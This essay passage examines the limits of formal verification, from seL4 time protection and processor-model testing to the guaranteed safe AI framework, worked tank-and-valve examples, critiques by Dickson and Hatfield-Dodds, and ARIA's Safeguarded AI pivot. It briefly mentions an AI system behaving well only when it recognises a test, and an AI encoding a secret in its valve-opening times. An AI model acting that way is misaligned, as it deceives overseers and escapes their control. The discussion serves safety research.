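Error-correcting memory and more frequent refreshing make Rowhammer harder, but software proofs can't restore what a faulty chip loses. For timing leaks between programs, an operating system can do more. In 2019 Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues described a set of mechanisms for seL4 called time protection:

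- **Dividing shared caches.** Each program gets memory whose addresses map to its own part of the cache. If a cache has 1,024 slots of 64 bytes for successive addresses, it spans 16 memory pages of 4,096 bytes, so the system can sort pages into 16 groups and give each program different ones.
- **Clearing private state.** When the processor switches programs, seL4 resets the small caches and the record of past guesses, which the programs use in turn.
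- **Padding the switch.** Clearing a cache takes longer if the last program wrote a lot of data, so seL4 waits until a fixed time has passed before the next program starts.

These mechanisms work only if the processor lets software reset everything that affects timing, and the researchers found that common processors didn't. Programs on different cores can also slow each other down by competing for the connection to memory, which seL4 can't divide without hardware support. Time protection only separates programs from each other, so it doesn't stop a server from leaking a key through the timing of its own replies.

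Compilers can also introduce timing leaks. Bhargavan warns that they can turn constant-time code into code that branches on a secret. Cryspen tries to limit the problem through careful coding, but it doesn't prove that libcrux's compiled code is free of such leaks.

### Testing a processor model

People test a processor model by running the same instructions on the model and on a real chip, starting from the same state, and comparing the registers and memory afterwards. Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen did this with Arm development boards for a model they published in 2010. Monniaux and Boulmé mention a later Arm model, written in the Sail language, which its developers tested against Arm's own validation suite. Monniaux and Boulmé consider such testing the most useful next step for CompCert, although CompCert can't simply adopt the Sail model because CompCert describes memory more abstractly.

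The KVX processor has a special load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid address instead of crashing. A verified compiler's model of this instruction treated any address outside the program's own blocks of memory as invalid. The real chip checks only whole pages, so an address just past the end of a block usually counts as valid, and the load returns whatever is there. The proofs succeeded even though the model was wrong. A test that loaded from such an address on a real chip would probably have exposed the mistake.

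However, comparing registers and memory would not reveal Spectre, because the chip produces the right final values. It would probably not reveal Rowhammer either, because bits flip only after a great many accesses to the same rows within a fraction of a second.

### Proofs as social processes

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued long before these studies that program proofs couldn't deliver what their supporters promised. Their 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, points out that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, taught it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, which tends to expose errors. They rarely trust it because of a formal derivation. The paper argues that nobody would read program proofs, which are long and dull, so they would never get this scrutiny. It adds that the specifications of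 real programs are also long and messy, and that programs change too often for proofs to keep up.

Edsger Dijkstra dismissed an earlier version of the paper as a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. A better reply is that a computer can do the dull reading. A proof-checking kernel applies the same checks to every line of a proof, so the objection about length is now much weaker. The objection about change is also weaker, because language models can repair many broken proofs.

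The objection about specifications still stands. Somebody has to read the 26,000 lines that the Signal theorems depend on, and the errors in libcrux's specification lasted 18 months partly because too few people looked at it. Kobeissi's audit and the study by Fonseca and colleagues are examples of the social process that De Millo and colleagues had in mind, applied to specifications and interfaces instead of proofs. A 2019 post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, quotes at length Csmith's results for CompCert, which are evidence in favour of verification.

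### Proofs and physical machines

James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof could guarantee what a program will do when a machine runs it. He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how a physical process behaves.

The article caused an uproar. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that no serious researcher made the claim the article attacked, because everyone in the field knew that proofs are about models. Hoare had already written in 1969 that the reliability of the electronics would remain a limit. The logician Jon Barwise took a middle position, treating verification as a branch of applied mathematics. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand is also a proof about a model, and it is still worth doing.

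Machine checking doesn't answer Fetzer's point, because a proof kernel checks only the mathematics, and Rowhammer shows that the point matters in practice. But his argument doesn't establish how much observation a program needs, and proofs can greatly reduce that amount. Testers have to observe every unproved program separately, whereas tests of one processor model support all the machine-code theorems that rely on it. A week of testing the RISC-V model therefore strengthens the results for all 123 libraries.

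## Guarantees about effects in the physical world

The theorems about the RISC-V libraries and libsignal do not cover what happens after a program's output leaves the model of the processor. If that output opens a valve or starts a DNA synthesiser, people mostly care about the physical effects, and proving anything about those requires a mathematical model of the program's surroundings.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proofs of this kind for AI systems. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

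| Component | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A situation and an action by the AI system | What could happen as a result |
| Safety specification | A possible course of events, in the world model's terms | Whether it is acceptable |
| Verifier | The AI system or its proposed action, the world model and the specification | A proof, or a limit on the probability of a violation |

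Without a world model, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs. It could prove that a controller sends the command "open" at a certain pressure reading, but not that the tank never bursts. With a world model, it can act as a gatekeeper that allows an action only if a proof shows it is safe. This works even if the AI system is a neural network that nobody understands. Melo and colleagues' filter works similarly, but its judge evaluates only outputs.

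Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't support strong safety claims. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may get used to these cars and drive more aggressively around them. Testing also can't easily rule out the possibility that an AI system recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

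### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
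| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | Fuzzing based on inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
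| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

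They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. For formal proofs, level 9 is enough, since people only have to understand the checker. On this scale, Anthropic's no-crash theorems combine a level 9 verifier with a level 3 specification. One system can also mix levels, for example by using a precise model of its sensors and a much weaker one of the people nearby.

A black-box simulator ranks low even if its predictions are accurate. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that current learned models are good at predicting what is likely, but usually come without a statement of their assumptions, uncertainty or limits. Such a model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular car if its view gets worse, and at what point it can no longer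 drive safely.

### A valve and a faulty sensor

Suppose a heated tank may burst if its pressure reaches 10 bar. Every second, a program reads a pressure sensor. It opens a relief valve if the reading is 8 bar or more, and otherwise closes it. The world model consists of these assumptions:

- The reading is within 0.5 bar of the true pressure.
- Unless the valve is fully open, the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per second, even at full heat.
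- The valve is fully open within 2 seconds of the command.
- While the valve is fully open, the pressure falls.

The safety specification requires the pressure to stay below 10 bar. The program leaves the valve closed only if the reading is below 8, which means the true pressure is below 8.5. One second later, at the next reading, the pressure is below 8.7. If the program now opens the valve, the pressure can rise by at most another 0.4 bar before the valve is fully open. So if the pressure starts below 8.5 bar, it never reaches 9.1.

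Suppose dirt blocks the pipe to the sensor and the reading sticks at 7. The program correctly keeps the valve closed, and the pressure can reach 10 bar in 15 seconds. The program has no bug and every step of the proof is valid, but the first assumption is false. DARPA's red team exploited this kind of error in the ground vehicle with the poorly modelled brakes.

Let M mean that all the assumptions hold for a year. Any harm during that year happens either with M true or with M false, so

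P(harm) = P(harm and M) + P(harm and not M) ≤ P(harm and M) + P(not M)

A proof limits only the first term on the right. Suppose a proof shows that this term is below 10^−9, and suppose there is a 1% chance that some assumption fails during the year. The probability of harm is then at most 1.0000001%. Lowering the first term to 10^−12 with a better proof would barely change this limit, but halving the second term would roughly halve it. The real risk may be well below 1% because some failures are harmless. For example, a sensor stuck at 9 keeps the valve open. But the proof doesn't show how much lower the risk is.

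The 1% has to be estimated from experience. If 299 similar tanks run for a year and no assumption fails, one can be 95% confident that the annual failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. Showing in the same way that the rate is below 10^−9 would take about three billion tank-years. The tanks in the test must also resemble the tanks in use, so the framework still has the weakness of testing that its proponents point out, but only in its assumptions.

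Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of the limit for systems that act in steps. If a world model that has been right so far has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at the next step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step per second and ε = 10^−9, the chance that the guarantee fails is at most about 0.009% over a day and 3.1% over a year.

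### Conservative models

The proof covers every rate of pressure increase up to 0.2 bar per second, including rates that change from one second to the next, so nobody has to know exactly how fast the tank heats up. This is called over-approximation, because the model allows everything the real system can do and usually more. The model doesn't assign probabilities to the rates, so it can't get those probabilities wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way. The model could let an operator set the heater to any level at any time, and the verifier would have to show that the tank is safe whatever the operator chooses.

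The more possibilities a model allows, the less likely it is to be wrong, but the harder it is to prove anything useful. If the engineers allow for a sensor error of 1.5 bar instead of 0.5, a reading just below 8 could mean a pressure of almost 9.5, which could rise to almost 10.1 before the valve is fully open, so the proof fails. Lowering the program's threshold from 8 to 7 makes the proof work again, but the valve may now open at a true pressure of only 5.5 bar and waste a lot of steam. At the extreme, if the model for a self-driving car lets any other car swerve into it at any moment, no way of driving is provably safe.

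For more complicated systems, the verifier often needs a certificate, which plays the same role as a loop invariant. One kind, a Lyapunov function, is a quantity that keeps shrinking as the system runs, much as r shrinks in Hoare's division program. Suppose a controller multiplies a temperature error x by some unknown number between −0.5 and 0.5 at each step. Then x² falls to at most a quarter of its previous value each time, so the error shrinks toward zero whatever the unknown numbers are. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* proposes training neural networks to find such functions when a system is too complicated for people to find them by hand. A small trusted checker would then test each one.

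### Monitors and backups

Engineers can also check the assumptions while the system runs. If the tank has two sensors and each is within 0.5 bar of the truth, their readings differ by at most 1 bar. A larger difference proves that an assumption has failed, and a monitor can then open the valve. If one sensor sticks at 7 bar, the monitor is certain to detect the fault once the pressure exceeds 8.5 bar, and the valve is fully open before the pressure reaches 9.1. But if the sensor sticks at 7.9, the difference may not exceed 1 bar until the pressure is about 9.4, and the pressure may reach 10 before the valve is open. Engineers therefore also have to prove that the monitor reacts in time.

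The monitor also misses any fault that affects both sensors. If each sensor has a 1% chance of failing per year and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. But if the same pipe leads to both sensors and has a 0.2% chance per year of getting blocked, the chance of losing both is at least 0.2%, or 20 times as high.

A backup controller makes it possible to use an unverified AI system. Suppose an AI model runs the heater and the valve to save energy, and a simple verified program can take over and open the valve. Every second, the verified program checks whether it could still keep the tank safe if it took over one second later. With one working sensor, it can if the reading is below 8.9. The pressure is then below 9.4, one second later it is below 9.6, and it stays below 10 while the valve opens. Below that reading, the AI model can issue any command,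 so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's goals or competence. It still depends on the sensor and the valve.

This design only works if a safe state exists and the backup can reach it in time. A backup can easily open a valve, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous, so the car's backup must be able to bring it to a safe stop. No backup can restore a safe state once a virus has escaped from a laboratory.

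Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and then requiring a new verification. Approving the system one day at a time doesn't by itself reduce the risk over a year, because 365 daily risks of 0.009% still add up to about 3%. Shorter periods help if somebody tests the sensor and valve between them, or if new measurements allow a more accurate model.

An AI system can also misuse its freedom to choose among safe actions, for example by encoding a secret in the exact times it opens the valve. Ammann has suggested requiring a proof that only the proposed solution meets the specification. The system could then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. But most practical tasks have many good solutions, so the specification would have to pick one, such as the cheapest. Proving that a plan is the cheapest is usually much harder than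 proving that it is safe.

### Physics, biology and initial conditions

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that this framework would not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified its landing software, but they had not proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

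Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. Dickson argues that precisely predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. The simulation would also need accurate initial conditions. A detailed map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so mapping the whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

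Ammann and Steve Omohundro, who both contributed to the framework paper, replied to these objections. Ammann argued that a guarantee needs a model that is never wrong about what can happen, not one that predicts exactly what will happen. The tank example shows that this answers the objection about initial conditions for simple machines, because the proof works for every starting pressure below 8.5 bar and nobody has to measure the position of every molecule. Ammann also mentioned a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, where three extra springs were a good enough model of the soft rubber on its bat. But this model had no proven limit on its error, so the example shows only that a simple model can be good enough to win games, which is a much lower standard than a guarantee.

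Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter and that each engineering discipline has reliable models based on it. The engineering models are the stronger part of this argument, because nobody can calculate from particle physics when a weld will crack. Engineers rely on measured strengths and safety margins, and the margins are a kind of over-approximation.

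Ammann suggested checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell by interacting with any protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus would count as harmless to people. This avoids simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check is sound only if the model covers every way into a cell. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the surface of cells, so a model that included only proteins could miss them. The method would also miss DNA that does harm in another way, such as a gene that lets bacteria produce a toxin.

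Omohundro's solution for DNA synthesisers is simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse all others. The proof would then have to show that the machine compares sequences correctly and resists tampering, which requires no biology. This is a good example of designing a system so that its safety can be proved, and it largely meets Dickson's objection for this machine. However, researchers would have to wait for approval of every new sequence, and the board could make mistakes. Someone might also join several permitted pieces into a dangerous one.

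The more ambitious goal appears in the framework paper itself, one of whose examples is an AI agent that verifies whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structures cause disease. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The permitted list avoids that problem but is a much more modest proposal.

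### People and language

Dickson doubts that anyone can model people well enough to prove that a chatbot will not mislead them. The model's builders don't know who will read an answer or where it will be reposted, and even a real photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Ammann conceded most of this, and thinks natural language is too open-ended for the method, as are problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Electricity grids, supply chains and industrial processes are better suited, because engineers understand them well and their behaviour isn't chaotic.

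The same difficulty applies to software that can act on other software. Proving that a program can't be hacked requires a model of the program and of what attackers can send it, while proving that it can't damage anything else on the internet requires a model of everything it might connect to, including undiscovered bugs. The first kind of proof protects a water company's control system from an AI attacker. The second would be needed to release a powerful AI agent with a guarantee that it does no harm, and neither reply shows how to get it. Omohundro said the aim was mainly to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, so this difficulty limits what people should expect from the proposal more than it refutes it.

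### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, and supports formal verification as one method among several. Hatfield-Dodds objects that guaranteed safe AI has "just moved" the problem of safety "around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

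In the limit on P(harm), this problem now appears in the term P(not M). Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but a careful engineer could also list the tank's assumptions without proving anything. The proof additionally shows that the listed assumptions are enough to keep the pressure below 10 bar. If the engineer left out how quickly the valve opens, the proof would fail. But the proof can't reveal that the tank has rusted and will burst at 8 bar, because the specification assumes that the tank is safe below 10 bar. So the framework helps identify the assumptions that the proof needs, but not dangers that nobody put into the model.

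Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a model good enough for one dangerous plan to succeed could still miss others, and a defender needs a model that misses none. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't audit.

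Hatfield-Dodds's other objections concern the AI system itself. One is that model weights are far too complicated for formal verification. The framework avoids this problem by checking the system's actions, as proof-carrying code checks programs. Another is that restricting an AI to answering questions is an unstable safety measure, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking for the best next action and carrying it out automatically. A gatekeeper stops this only where people have installed one. In reply, Omohundro proposes building gatekeepers into important hardware and infrastructure, which would require very broad agreement.

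Dickson also asked how anyone would know that a proof describes the actual machine, down to its wiring. For software this is fairly easy, since a user can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the program with the one in the proof. For a physical machine, Ammann suggested tamper-resistant hardware that can prove its identity. That would help with the electronics but wouldn't show that a valve, for example, is the right size. Ammann's 2026 thesis still lists transferring such assurances between organisations as an open challenge.

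Finally, Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs but not with modelling and specification, at least until superintelligence, when it would be too late. The 2026 proofs confirm the first prediction, but the second now looks too pessimistic for software. Agents have reproduced thousands of CPython functions in Lean and written specifications that match recorded runs of real systems, largely because they could compare a model with the program thousands of times an hour. Testing a model of a tank requires slow and expensive experiments, and testing a model of a body even more so. Progress on software is therefore only weak evidence that AI can model and specify physical systems.

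### ARIA's move to cybersecurity

The largest test of the framework was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, the framework paper's first author, designed the programme. The plan was to develop modelling tools, train AI systems to use them, and then show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains with mathematical safety guarantees. The demonstration was meant to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

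ARIA (2025) had planned to give one organisation £18 million for the machine-learning part, but it cancelled the grant in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills without a special project. The programme instead put more money into its tools and widened their purpose to include verifying software and hardware as well as controlling physical systems. Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall as a first demonstration, partly because researchers get feedback much faster in information technology.

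The programme then cancelled its planned second call for projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and moved its applications to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason for the change. The original plan assumed that developers might not release the most dangerous AI models openly, so that gatekeepers could control their use. ARIA now considers that assumption false. In a new thesis in May 2026, Ammann, who has since taken over as director, also calls timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with more secure software.

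In the same month, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, explained why cybersecurity is a good place to start. In what it calls "pure cyber", attackers can only send bits through wires, so engineers can in principle specify everything a program may do with those bits and prove that it does nothing else. The definition excludes social engineering, wrong settings, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for only 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

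ARIA wants the components built under the call to be attacked as well as proved correct, because a specification may be incomplete and the model of the attacker may leave something out. Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent red team to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose a new target. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, teams can still apply, and ARIA reviews applications quarterly.

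ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress, the threat of cyberattacks and the need for quick results. It hasn't reported that a project seeking guarantees about physical systems failed, so the change doesn't prove that such guarantees are impossible. Its existing cyber-physical projects also continued. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

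But because of the change, the demonstration that might have answered Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds hasn't happened. ARIA's argument for cybersecurity also fits their objections quite well, because it depends on a boundary that engineers can specify completely, and a body or an economy has no such boundary. The basic tools are unfinished too. ARIA's *Funded projects* still includes active work on the mathematical languages for writing conservative world models. Ammann's thesis sets out a plan to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme ends in late 2027 and may or may not call for more applications before then.
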